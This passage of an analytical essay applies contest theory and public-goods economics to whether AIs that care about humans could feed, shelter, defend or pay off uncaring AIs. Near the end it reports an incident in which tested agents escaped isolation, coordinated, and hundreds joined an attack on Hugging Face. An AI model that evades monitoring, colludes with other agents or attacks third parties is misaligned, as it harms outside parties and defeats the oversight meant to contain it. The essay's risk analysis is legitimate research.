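How often a protector has to succeed depends on whether it hunts the attacker or guards the attacker's targets. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) compares two situations that intelligence agencies face. When several agencies hunt for a terrorist network, any agency that uncovers a plot can expose the whole network, so one success is enough. When terrorists attack a country, they need only one success, so the agencies have to prevent every attack. Similarly, a caring AI has to succeed only once if it shuts down an encroacher's factories, but if it guards the places where humans live, it has to succeed everywhere the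 encroacher might strike.

Hunting therefore looks easier, but the caring AI has to identify the dangerous AI before it does any harm, and other uncaring AIs that were not in conflict with the hunter may start to see it as a threat. If the encroachers act independently, defeating one doesn't stop the rest. A hunter with an even chance against each of nine encroachers would beat all nine only 0.2% of the time.

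Chowdhury and Topolyan show that effort is divided as it is for other best-shot and weakest-link goods. One member of a hunting side does all the work, and it may value winning only a quarter as much as another member does. On a guarding side, the member that values success least limits everyone's effort. If ten AIs each guarded a region against the release of a virus and one didn't care, the virus could be released in that AI's region.

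### The odds in a fight

Economists describe a fight with a contest success function, which turns the two sides' efforts into their chances of winning. The most common version depends on the ratio of the efforts. Let $s$ be the caring side's share of the fighting capacity that the two sides use against each other, and let $m$ set how strongly superiority counts. The caring side then wins with probability

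$$p = \frac{s^m}{s^m + (1-s)^m}$$

At $m = 1$, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total capacity, so a caring side with 10% of the capacity wins 10% of the time. At $m = 2$, its chance falls to $0.01/(0.01 + 0.81)$, or about 1.2%.

| Caring side's share | $m = 0.5$ | $m = 1$ | $m = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
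| 70% | 60% | 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 99% |

Only the AIs that take part in the fight count toward the share. Suppose a caring AI holds 10% of the world's fighting capacity, a single encroacher holds 5%, and the AIs with the other 85% stay out of it. The caring AI's share is then two thirds, and its chance of winning is 67% at $m = 1$ and 80% at $m = 2$. If all the other AIs joined the encroacher, the caring AI's share would fall to 10%. Indifferent AIs are therefore much less dangerous if they stay out of the fight than if they all want the same land.

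Defenders often have an advantage because they can prepare the ground. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, mention an old rule of thumb that an attacking army needs about three times the defender's forces at the point where it tries to break through. If each unit of defence is worth $d$ units of attack, the formula becomes

$$p = \frac{(ds)^m}{(ds)^m + (1-s)^m}$$

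With $d = 3$, a caring side with a 10% share wins 25% of the time at $m = 1$ and 10% at $m = 2$. It needs $d = 9$ for an even chance, whatever the value of $m$. If attack has the advantage, with $d = 0.5$, the caring side's chances fall to 5% at $m = 1$ and 0.3% at $m = 2$.

Nobody knows what $m$ would be for a fight between AIs, but Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) offers an indirect clue. It finds that anarchy among armed rivals can last only if $m is low enough, meaning that fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns, and if the rivals' incomes stay above the minimum they need to survive. So if many AIs have shared power for a long time without one conquering the rest, $m$ may be low, which would help a small caring AI. This evidence is weak, because the AIs might instead have kept the peace by agreement, or none may have tried conquest yet.

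The formula may be wrong. The economist Christian Ewerhart notes that it doesn't match accounts of military practice, in which extra troops bring increasing returns until a side outnumbers its opponent and decreasing returns after that. To fix this, Hirshleifer proposed a formula in 1989 in which the odds depend on the difference between the forces instead of their ratio.

The choice of formula greatly affects a small defender's odds. Under the ratio formula, 1 unit against 9 has the same chance of winning as 10 against 90. Under a difference formula that gives 1 against 9 a 31% chance, 10 against 90 has only a 0.03% chance. So under the difference formula, a caring AI that kept a constant tenth of the world's forces would become less able to protect anyone as all the AIs grew.

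### What each side would spend

So far the share $s$ has measured the forces that the two sides actually use, but a caring AI may own a great deal and still put little effort into defending humans. Varian shows that when success depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, the result depends on each side's cost of effort divided by the value it puts on winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender only has to make enough effort to keep it away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort while the attacker keeps attacking.

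For example, suppose a caring AI values human survival at 10, an encroacher values the humans' land at 20, and each loses 1 per unit of effort. The ratio of loss to value is 0.10 for the caring AI and 0.05 for the encroacher, so the encroacher keeps pushing. If the terrain is so good for defence that the encroacher loses 3 per unit of attack, its ratio rises to 0.15 and it gives up. An advantage to defence can therefore let an AI that cares only mildly about humans still protect them.

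The ratio formula leads to a similar conclusion. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, survey models in which each side decides how much to spend. One of their results implies that, with $m = 1$ and a single place to fight over, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined stakes. If human survival is worth $v$ to the caring AI and the place is worth $w$ to the encroacher, humans are safe with probability

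$$\frac{v}{v + w}$$

Wealth doesn't appear in this expression, provided both sides can afford what they want to spend.

In the supply example, AI B owned 300,000 units of wealth and would pay at most 30 to keep humans alive, while AI A owned 600,000 and would pay nothing. Suppose the Earth's farmland is worth 6,000 to A. If both used all their wealth to contest the farmland, B would have a one-in-three chance of winning at $m = 1$. Given what each has at stake, however, B's chance is only 30/6,030, or 0.5%. B cares enough to build a habitat for a few thousand people, but hardly enough to contest the farmland. If the habitat's site is worth only 10 to A, B's chance of keeping it is 30/40, or 75%.

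The resources required to supply humans depend on what they need, but defending them requires a caring AI to match its opponent. An AI with only a tiny concern for humans can therefore devote enough resources to feed them but far too few to defend them. Caring AIs have the best chance of protecting humans where an encroaching AI has little to gain, such as in a remote place without useful minerals.

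Supplying humans can also weaken the AI that protects them. In the growth example above, an AI that paused for a month while another AI of the same initial size doubled ended up with a third of their combined size. If fighting capacity is proportional to size, its chance of beating the other AI drops from 50% to 33% at $m = 1$, and to 20% at $m = 2$.

### Holding many places

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to break through only one. If each of 100 independent places holds with 99% reliability, the chance that they all hold is

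$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

At 90% reliability, the chance is less than 1 in 30,000. As on Hirshleifer's island, protection depends on the weakest point, but here an attacking AI can choose where to strike.

The defender's position is even worse once spending is counted. In the equilibrium that Kovenock and Roberson take from Clark and Konrad, a defender has a 99% chance of holding each of 100 places only if it values success 99 times as much as the attacker does. It also spends 99 times as much, and still loses the overall contest 63% of the time. Its spending then equals its expected gain, so it would do equally well by giving up. If there are more places, or it values success less, it sometimes gives up without a fight. Clark and Konrad find that even an advantage at each place doesn't save the defender if there are many places.

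The limit can be written as a number of places. A defender in this model always fights only if the number is no more than

$$n = 1 + \frac{v}{w}$$

A caring AI that values human survival ten times as much as the encroacher values its prize can commit itself to at most 11 places.

Chance plays a large part in that model. Kovenock and Roberson also describe a model in which the larger force always wins at each place. The attacker strikes at most one place, chosen at random, and sometimes doesn't attack. With 100 places and a defender who values success 200 times as much as the attacker does, the attacker strikes half the time and succeeds in half of those attacks, so the defender holds every place 75% of the time. The defender has to protect every place equally because it can't know which one the attacker will pick, and on average it uses 200 times as many resources as the attacker.

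In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested both models with people. They found that attackers struck at most one target even in the model with more chance, where in theory they should attack every target. An AI might calculate better than those players, but attacking at most one target would also suit an encroacher that wanted to use few resources, since it leaves the defender to use more.

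Some defences avoid the problem by covering every place at once. Kovenock and Roberson call these infrastructure investments, and give the example of a command centre that takes no more resources to serve all battlefields than to serve one. A vaccine is partly like this, because its design only has to be found once, but every person still needs a dose. One caring AI could probably provide several such defences for the whole world, which would bring protection back toward best-shot.

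### Why shelters are easier to defend

A defence against a virus has to work everywhere, but a defence of land does not. If 100 regions each contain 1% of humanity and each independently has a 99% chance of holding out, there is a 63% chance of losing at least one region, but on average 99% of people keep their homes. A defender of the whole Earth could accept such losses and still keep most people alive.

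For minimal survival, having more places to defend can even favour the defender, because humans need only one shelter to last. The attacker must win everywhere, so the model applies with the roles reversed. Suppose an attacker values destroying every shelter nine times as much as the caring AI values saving one. A single shelter would survive 10% of the time. With ten shelters, each still falls 90% of the time, but all ten fall only 35% of the time, so some humans survive in 65% of cases.

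An uncaring AI would usually be less determined than this attacker, because it has no reason to hunt down the last humans. It may take the material in one shelter and ignore another. But ten shelters are not independent if the same weapon or software fault can defeat them all, and each extra shelter needs its own supplies.

The caring AI may thus be able to defend a few shelters even if it can't defend the whole Earth. It can put them where the land is worth little, has a short perimeter to guard, and doesn't need to save every shelter. These advantages shrink if an encroacher intends to use all the matter on the planet, because it then has a use for every site.

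### What happens as both sides grow

Powerful AIs could build far larger forces than states have today. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask whether attackers or defenders benefit when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion. In two simple cases, they find that this growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

One case is an invasion across a front with several possible points of attack. The defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its forces at one point. But only so many troops can fight usefully at one point, so as both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough at every point and surprise no longer helps the attacker.

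In the other case, the attacker and the defender both search for flaws in software, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If both search a little, they will mostly find different flaws, but if both search a great deal, the defender will find nearly all of them and can repair them.

The next table applies their formulas to two cases in which both sides invest equally. In the first, there are ten points of attack, each with room for 1 unit, and attackers need twice the defender's force at a point. In the second, a system has ten flaws.

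| Investment by each side | Force that breaks through | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the invasion model, a larger attacker does no better once the defender has 5 units. Even an army of 45 can't break through, because it can't fit more than 1 unit at any point. Under the ratio formula, a defender with a tenth of the forces had a 10% chance at $m = 1$, so the two models' results differ sharply on whether a small caring AI can hold out.

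The invasion model also helps to explain the appeal of shelters. A complete defence of a front with 1,000 points of attack would need 500 units, while a shelter with a single point of attack would need only half a unit. However, the model allows only one round of fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that several rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not examined this in depth, and an AI with nine times the defender's resources could attack repeatedly.

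They give four conditions that together produce the pattern. A fully defended point must be safe. The defender must have enough resources to defend every point fully. Until it does so, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must succeed if and only if it succeeds at one or more points. For humans, the second condition is most in doubt.

Missile defence probably fails to meet that condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if a defender fired too many at once. Suppose each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time and the defender fires one at each. On average, 1 missile gets through in an attack of 10, and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. To let only 1 of the 1,000 through, the defender would need three interceptors for every missile. Growth on both sides then favours the attacker at every scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe think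 defence against drone swarms might eventually follow the more favourable pattern, since drones can hover and coordinate, but the two are far from certain. They left attacks with pathogens to future work, although a pandemic is the clearest case in which one AI could kill most people.

Their analysis bears directly on AI, because AI can multiply the number of weapons a side controls and the number of software flaws it finds. In 2019 they judged the short-run effect of automated flaw-finding to be ambiguous. More searching could help attackers first, but different tools might find the same flaws, which would help defenders. In the long run, they thought defence would clearly gain if its tools found a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. AI tools have since become much better at finding flaws, but whether attackers or defenders benefit depends on how many flaws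 remain after defenders have searched and how quickly defenders repair the ones they find. A known flaw in the automated farms or power stations that humans depend on remains dangerous until it is repaired.

### One bad apple or one good one

An online forum discussion about whether to concentrate advanced AI development in a single project centered on the same disagreement. The discussion was about companies and the AIs they build, in a world where governments still have power.

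One commenter compared each project to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned AIs, which do what their developers intend, and misaligned ones. More projects mean more draws, and a bad draw matters more than a good one because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. The commenter expected humanity to lose if attackers and protectors had similar resources, because humans die easily, a few might give in to threats, and engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons seem to favour attack. An aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one would therefore help little.

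In the contest formula, this means that $d$ is well below 1. The commenter guessed that some new technologies favour attackers by less than 1,000 to 1 but certainly by more than 1 to 1. If the ratio were 10 to 1 and $m = 1$, a protector with the same resources as the attacker would win about 9% of the time, and would need 91% of the combined resources for an even chance.

A supporter of having several projects called this the "one bad apple spoils the bunch" view and replied that "one good apple saves the bunch" was also plausible. A single responsible company could find a way to align AIs and share it, show convincingly that ordinary training produces AIs that seek power, or develop safety practices that others could afford to copy. Evidence that AIs were scheming against their developers would change how every company and regulator behaved.

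The first commenter doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors, and thought that the defences most likely to work would amount to central control of AI development. The commenter still thought that each of the three achievements, if it happened, might meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, with a 75% chance for a shared alignment method, 30% for the evidence, and 20% for the safety practices.

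The supporter concluded that the good-apple view wins by a large margin at current capability levels and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AIs can design world-ending weapons. The other commenter disagreed, and the discussion ended there.

Much of the good-apple case depends on knowledge spreading from one project to the rest, which makes it a best-shot argument like the one AI Impacts made about technical safety. The case is much weaker once uncaring AIs hold power, because they have no reason to adopt a method that would make them care, and no regulator can force them to. A caring AI would then have to protect humans by fighting or bargaining. Part of the bad-apple case holds up better, since human bodies would be just as fragile. But its comparison of equal resources assumes that somebody is trying to destroy humanity, whereas an uncaring AI often has a different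 goal and may spend little effort on killing anyone.

### The combined condition

The three parts of survival combine into one condition, in which only the AIs able to do lethal harm have to abstain:

$$\text{Survival} = \text{Supply and (Abstention or Protection)}$$

An AI counts as abstaining here even if it holds back because somebody has paid it or a coalition has deterred it. For harm that accumulates, such as waste heat, abstention means the AIs together stay below the lethal level. The condition has to hold for every kind of harm, since a defence against viruses does not protect humans from heat.

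If the parts are independent, their chances combine simply. Let $P_S$ be the chance of enough supply, $P_A$ the chance that all the dangerous AIs abstain, and $P_P$ the chance that protection succeeds when they don't. Then

$$P(\text{survival}) = P_S\,\bigl[P_A + (1 - P_A)\,P_P\bigr]$$

With invented values of 90%, 20% and 10%, humans have a 25% chance of surviving. The next table shows the effect of raising each value by ten percentage points.

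| Change | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Supply from 90% to 100% | 28% |
| Abstention from 20% to 30% | 33% |
| Protection from 10% to 20% | 32% |

In this example, another AI willing to feed humans would add little to their chance of survival, even if it made their food supply certain. A slightly better chance that the dangerous AIs hold back, or that somebody can stop them, would add more than twice as much.

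In practice, the parts are probably not independent. The AI that feeds humans may also defend them, and if it loses the fight, humans lose their food as well as their defense. Protection can also fail when the defender wins, because a war between AIs could ruin the farmland or break open the shelters they were fighting over.

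## Paying or compelling uncaring AIs to refrain

A caring AI might lose a fight with an encroacher, or win it and find the farmland ruined. It could instead offer the encroacher something in exchange for staying off the land. An uncaring AI won't hold back for the humans' sake, but it isn't hostile to them either, so it should accept any offer worth more to it than what it would gain by encroaching.

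### How payments change the type

Suppose each of several uncaring AIs could kill most humans on its own, so that abstention is a weakest-link good. Let $g_i$ be what the $i$-th of them would gain by encroaching, and $b_j$ the most that the $j$-th caring AI would pay for human survival. If the caring AIs pool their money, they can pay all the others to refrain when

$$\sum b_j \ge \sum g_i$$

When others can pay an AI to refrain, the least restrained AI no longer decides the outcome. Abstention becomes a threshold good, with the threshold met when total payments cover the sum of the AIs' prices for refraining.

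That price depends on what the AI's rivals do. In the growth model above, an AI that paused while an equal rival kept growing lost a third of its share, so the payment would have to cover that loss. If both paused, they would lose almost nothing. A single contract that takes effect only when every dangerous AI has signed could therefore be far cheaper than separate deals.

### Giving money or giving help

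Economists have asked why a selfish participant would help the weakest contributor. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) quotes Simon Vicary's 1990 remark that some transfers of this kind "involve no altruism on the part of donors". For example, an islander with a high dyke may gain more by raising his neighbour's dyke than by raising his own.

*Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) reviews the theory that Vicary, Richard Cornes (1993) and others built on this idea. Unless the participants are identical, weakest-link equilibria are inefficient, so some participants could do better without anyone doing worse. A transfer to the weakest contributor can then benefit everyone, unlike a transfer between contributors under summation.

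For example, suppose that in the model Lei and colleagues use, a rich country has 8.25 units of wealth and a poor one has 1.75, and that each, if alone, would spend two thirds of its wealth (an illustrative share) on the public good. Without aid, the poor country contributes 1.17 units and the rich one matches it, since anything more would be wasted. The rich country does best by giving the poor one 2.25 units, after which each contributes 2.67. The rich country then keeps only 3.33 units instead of 7.08, but it prefers this outcome because the public good has more than doubled.

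Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, compare gifts of money with gifts in kind, where the donor adds directly to the recipient's contribution. They find that money can be better for both donor and recipient if they are equally efficient at producing the good. Caparrós and Finus note that gifts in kind basically turn a weakest-link good into a summation good, because anyone can make up for anyone else's shortfall.

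Lei and colleagues tested both kinds of gift on 140 students in New Zealand, who played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In theory the two should have worked equally well, but money produced more of the good when the players' wealth was fairly similar, and gifts in kind produced more when it was very unequal. Given the choice, rich players preferred gifts in kind, even when money would have been better for them.

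In all these models, the recipient also wants the good. An uncaring AI would put nothing toward human survival however rich it became, so an unconditional gift of money would not help and might pay for more machines on the farmland. Help in kind could still work in some cases. For example, a caring AI could build the other AI a solar plant in orbit so that it no longer needs the land. Otherwise, the payment has to be conditional on the recipient refraining, and somebody has to check that it does.

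### Hold-outs

In an invented example, two caring AIs, C1 and C2, face three uncaring ones, U1, U2 and U3. Each uncaring AI could make the Earth uninhabitable by itself.

| AI | Gain from encroaching | Most it would pay for human survival |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 | 50 |
| C2 | 0 | 40 |
| U1 | 10 | 0 |
| U2 | 20 | 0 |
| U3 | 30 | 0 |

The three prices add up to 60. Neither caring AI would pay that alone, but together they would pay up to 90, so a deal is possible with 30 units to spare. Paying only U1 and U2 would be useless, since U3 would still encroach.

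Who gets the spare 30 units depends on bargaining. In the scheme that Caparrós and Finus analyse, each member of an agreement receives what it would get by staying out, plus a share of the surplus that reflects its bargaining power. With equal shares of 6, the uncaring AIs would receive 16, 26 and 36, and the caring ones would pay 78 in total. The size of the shares doesn't affect whether the agreement is stable, as long as there is a surplus to divide. But Caparrós and Finus assume that everyone benefits from the public good and that members divide the surplus without dispute.

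Suppose instead that U1 and U2 agree to 10 and 20, and U3 holds out for more. The caring AIs would still pay up to 60 for its agreement, so U3 can demand twice what it would gain by encroaching. If it asks for 61, the deal fails and humans die. U3 risks little by asking for too much, because it can still encroach and gain 30.

The caring AIs would be in a worse position if they had already paid U1 and U2. They could not get that money back, and human survival would still be worth 90 to them, so U3 could demand up to 90. Their total payments could then reach 120, more than survival is worth to them. A contract that pays nobody until everyone has signed avoids this.

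A hold-out has less power if the group can do without it. If humans could survive one encroacher, as they might with waste heat, the pool would need to pay only two of the three. U2 could then ask for no more than 30, because if it asked for more, the caring AIs would pay U3 instead. A caring AI that would settle for minimal survival could also fall back on a sealed habitat, as Brooks's islander could on his inland dyke. It would then pay the hold-out no more than the habitat would cost.

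### Threats made only to be paid off

Suppose a fourth uncaring AI, U4, has no use for the Earth. It would never have encroached, so C1 and C2 should not have to pay it. But it sees U1 receive 10 units, spends 2 on machines that could strip the farmland, and asks for 10 as well. Paying is still better for C1 and C2 than losing the humans. If two more AIs copy U4, the three of them raise the bill from 60 units to 90, which empties the pool. If one more did the same, C1 and C2 could not pay everyone, and humans would be in danger from AIs that were harmless before the payments began.

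The caring AIs could announce that they will pay only AIs that would have encroached anyway. If U4 believes this, it has no reason to spend the 2 units. But the caring AIs would have to tell a real plan from a bluff and be willing to refuse payment even when the machines already stand at the edge of the farmland. This kind of extortion works only against AIs that care about humans, and it works better the more they care.

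### Smallpox

Countries have strengthened weak links in practice, most successfully against smallpox. A country gets rid of a disease if it vaccinates at least a share $p_c = 1 - 1/R_0$ of its people, where $R_0$ is the number of people that one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. For polio, $R_0$ is about 6, so the share is 83%. The world gets rid of the disease only if every country reaches that level, as Barrett explains in *Global Disease Eradication*:

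$$\min(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N) \ge p_c$$

Smallpox, for example, returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it. Rich countries that had been free of smallpox for years also had to keep vaccinating, which cost the United States about $150 million a year.

The smallpox campaign ran from 1967 and cost about $23 million a year, according to the Center for Global Development. International donors gave $98 million, and the countries that still had smallpox spent $200 million. Barrett calculates in *Eradication versus control* that the United States would have gained about 50 times what it spent even if it had paid the donors' whole share.

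Even so, the donors almost failed to pay. The World Health Organization's members approved the first budget by only two votes, and Barrett reports that for seven years the donors' combined cash contributions were less than $200,000 a year. The United States contributed the most, but the campaign met its needs only after others, especially Sweden, made up the shortfall. To explain why the United States did not give more, Barrett suggests that it may have hoped others would pay, or thought that they ought to, and that no political group at home had much reason to lobby for the money.

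Smallpox eradication is a warning for caring AIs. In the volunteer's dilemma, the chance that nobody acts stays below 2% when the burden of acting is a fiftieth of the benefit. One case can't refute a probability, but Barrett (2007) concludes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that eradication "very nearly failed", although theory suggested that free riding should not have been a problem.

Smallpox eradication is a weaker precedent for paying unwilling parties. India gained about as much as the United States did, for an extra cost of about $17 million, and had already tried to eliminate the disease. Like many poor countries, it lacked the technical and managerial expertise, so outside help was enough. Ethiopia was closer to an uncaring AI because, as *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes, famine was a much bigger problem there than the mild smallpox in circulation. But Ethiopians could still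 catch smallpox, whereas an uncaring AI suffers no comparable harm when humans die.

In Barrett's model, there can also be cases where the last country left to eliminate a disease would lose by doing so, partly because its neighbours' vaccinations already protect it. The review *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* says that such a country would need targeted incentives or disincentives. The World Health Organization can offer help and publicly shame governments, but it cannot punish them.

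### Coalitions that punish encroachers

Threats can reduce the amount the caring AIs have to pay. If C1 and C2 could make any encroacher lose 15 units, U1 would refrain for nothing, U2 for 5 units and U3 for 15. The total price would fall from 60 to 20, which C1 could pay alone. A successful threat also uses almost no resources, since the caring AIs don't have to carry it out, whereas they always have to pay a successful bribe.

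A caring AI's threat to punish any AI that kills humans is hard to believe, because once humans are dead, the caring AI gains nothing by punishing their killer. To be believable, the punishment would have to start while humans were still alive, or benefit those who impose it.

One AI may also be too small to threaten anyone. Suppose there are ten AIs, and an encroacher gains 30 but loses 8 for each AI that refuses to trade with it. If three refuse, it loses 24 and still comes out ahead. If four refuse, it loses 32, which is more than it gains. Deterrence is then a threshold good that requires at least four AIs to take part.

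The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals whose breach in China was discussed above, used both a membership threshold and trade penalties. It could take effect only after at least eleven members, with at least two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it (*Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988). Members also had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Brack's *Trade and the Montreal Protocol* describes a ban on importing listed products that contained the chemicals. The ban did not apply to a non-member that could show it was keeping to the treaty's limits, so a country could avoid the penalty without joining.

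Such measures reverse the usual incentive. Normally an outsider enjoys a public good without contributing to it, so agreements tend to stay small. Caparrós and Finus contrast this with trade agreements that put tariffs on outsiders, where staying out becomes less attractive as the agreement grows and in most models everyone joins. The OECD reports that 163 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 1997.

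Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to the trade measures. Brack concludes that the measures did a good deal to attract members. He also reports that some negotiators saw this as a side effect and thought the main purpose was to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. If they were right, members had a selfish reason to enforce the ban, which would have made the threat more believable. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, are more sceptical, and count the treaty as a whole among those that mostly wrote down what countries would have done anyway.

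Similar penalties could in principle bring uncaring AIs into a coalition. Suppose only one of the ten AIs cares, and that an AI loses almost nothing by refusing to trade. An uncaring AI that joins gives up a gain of 30 but avoids the penalty for staying out. The first recruit would lose 8 by staying out, so it wants 22 to join. The second would lose 16 and wants 14, and the third would lose 24 and wants 6. With four members, the penalty rises to 32, so the other six join without payment. The caring AI has paid 42 in total. Without penalties, it would have had to pay 30 to each of nine AIs, or 270. It can then stop paying, because any member that left would lose 72 to gain 30.

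This calculation is very optimistic. If the refuser also lost 8 with each refusal, the first recruit would lose 64 by cutting off the eight outsiders, and would want 86 to join instead of 22. The finished coalition would also be fragile. Nine of its ten members would be enforcing a rule they don't want, only because each fears the others. If they agreed to drop the rule together, each would gain 30, and the caring AI could do little to stop them. The members of the Montreal Protocol had no such reason to abandon it together, because they all needed the ozone layer.

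### A deal on behalf of humans

Yudkowsky and Soares briefly consider such a bargain in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if people knew how to make one in ten AIs good, perhaps humanity could get a tenth of the universe by making many different AIs and hoping that the good ones "strike a deal for us". They reject the premise because they think that developers are nowhere near able to make even a tenth of their AIs care about people in the right way, and that adding more AIs doesn't fix this. It is still worth asking whether the deal would follow if the premise were true.

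A tenth is a natural guess if the good AIs hold a tenth of the power. Under the ratio formula with $m = 1$, they would have a 10% chance of winning everything in a war against all the others, so fighting would be worth about as much on average as a guaranteed tenth. With $m = 2$, their chance is only 1.2%. If war would also destroy a fifth of all resources, the good AIs could in that case expect to end up with about 1% by fighting, and the others with about 79%. Both sides would then prefer any division that gave the good AIs between 1% and 21% to war, and the exact share would depend on how well each side bargained.

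Human survival needs much less than a tenth of the universe. Greenblatt's upper estimate for keeping humans alive was a billionth, and even 1% would be ten million times that. The good AIs could trade some of their distant galaxies for an untouched Earth, which the other AIs want mainly for the head start it gives them. The AIs in the remark also seem to care about people a great deal. A mildly caring AI might make the same deal for a tenth of the universe and keep nearly all of that tenth for itself.

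The harder assumption is that both sides would keep the deal. The uncaring AIs would have to spare the Earth now and trust the good AIs to hand over galaxies that might be out of reach for millions of years. If the good AIs delivered their side first, the others could accept it and later take the Earth as well. Delivering in instalments would help, and so might contracts that the AIs could read and enforce automatically. But with no authority above them, each side would keep its word only while it had more to lose than to gain by breaking it. After the last instalment, the Earth would be safe only if the good AIs could defend it or the others no longer had a use for it.

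## How the number of AIs, their similarity and the passage of time change the odds

The examples so far fix the number of AIs that care about humans, but nobody would know that number in advance. Suppose instead that there are $n$ AIs and that each cares with probability $p$. The values of $p$ below are invented, but the way the odds change with $n$ doesn't depend much on which values are used.

### Independent draws

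If one AI's values carry no information about another's, their chances combine like separate rolls of a die. Where one caring AI is enough, humans survive unless every AI fails to care:

$$P_{\text{best-shot}} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Where all of them have to care, the chances multiply:

$$P_{\text{weakest-link}} = p^n$$

Where at least $k$ have to care, the chance is a sum over every sufficient number:

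$$P_{\text{threshold}} = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

With ten AIs and a 10% chance that each cares, humans survive 65% of the time under best-shot, 7% of the time if at least three have to care, and one time in ten billion under weakest-link.

| Number of AIs | At least one cares | At least three care | All care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
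| 10 | 65% | 7% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 30 | 96% | 59% | 1 in $10^{30}$ |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.8% | 1 in $10^{100}$ |

The middle column assumes that three caring AIs are enough however many AIs there are. That may be wrong if the AIs divide a fixed amount of wealth. Each of a hundred AIs would then own a tenth of what each of ten owned, and it could take thirty caring AIs to pay for what three paid for before. The chance that at least thirty of a hundred care is about one in 40 million. If $p$ were 40%, going from ten AIs to a hundred would instead raise the chance that enough of them care from 83% to over 98%. Dividing power among more AIs makes the outcome more predictable, which is good for humans only if the average AI cares enough.

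The condition in the last column is too strict, since an AI that doesn't care may still have no use for the humans' land, or too little power to do lethal damage. The relevant figure for abstention is the chance that an AI holds back for any reason. If that is 99% for each AI, there is a 90% chance that ten AIs all hold back, and a 37% chance that a hundred do. For even odds with ten AIs, each would have to be about 93% likely to hold back.

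### AIs that resemble one another

Independence is a strong assumption. Developers train their models on much of the same text, borrow one another's methods, and can run thousands of copies of a single model. A crude way to include this is to suppose that with probability $s$ all the AIs share one draw, so that either all care or none do, and that otherwise their draws are independent. Then

$$P_{\text{best-shot}} = sp + (1-s)\bigl[1-(1-p)^n\bigr], \qquad P_{\text{weakest-link}} = sp + (1-s)\,p^n$$

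The next table gives the results for ten AIs with $p$ at 10%.

| Chance that all share one draw | At least one cares | At least three care | All care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 7.0% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 38% | 8.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 16% | 9.7% | 9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Similarity among AIs lowers the odds of human survival if one caring AI is enough, and raises them if every AI has to care. If the AIs are identical, the type of good no longer matters, because ten identical AIs are as likely to care as one.

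Many AIs may also be copies of the same few models. If three developers each run thousands of copies of their own model, and either all of a developer's copies care or none do, the chance that at least one AI cares is 27%, the same as for three AIs. The extra copies add wealth and labor without raising that chance.

Copies can still act differently. In the experiment with ten-agent teams described earlier, the agents' errors were close to independent. So copies might share a disposition and still make separate mistakes, which is bad for humans. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of caring and, even if it cares, each of its hundred copies has a separate 1% chance of causing a lethal accident. Humans survive only if the model cares and no copy causes an accident. If the model cares, there is a 37% chance that all hundred copies avoid an accident, so the overall chance of survival is about 4%.

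### How alike current models are

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

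Shared mistakes on test questions are weak evidence of shared values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues tested values more directly by having models choose between pairs of possible outcomes. They found that the preferences of more capable models were more consistent and more like one another. But choices between imagined outcomes may not predict what an AI would do with real power, and convergence is only good for humans if the models converge on values that include caring about humans.

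An incident in July 2026 offers evidence from behaviour. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

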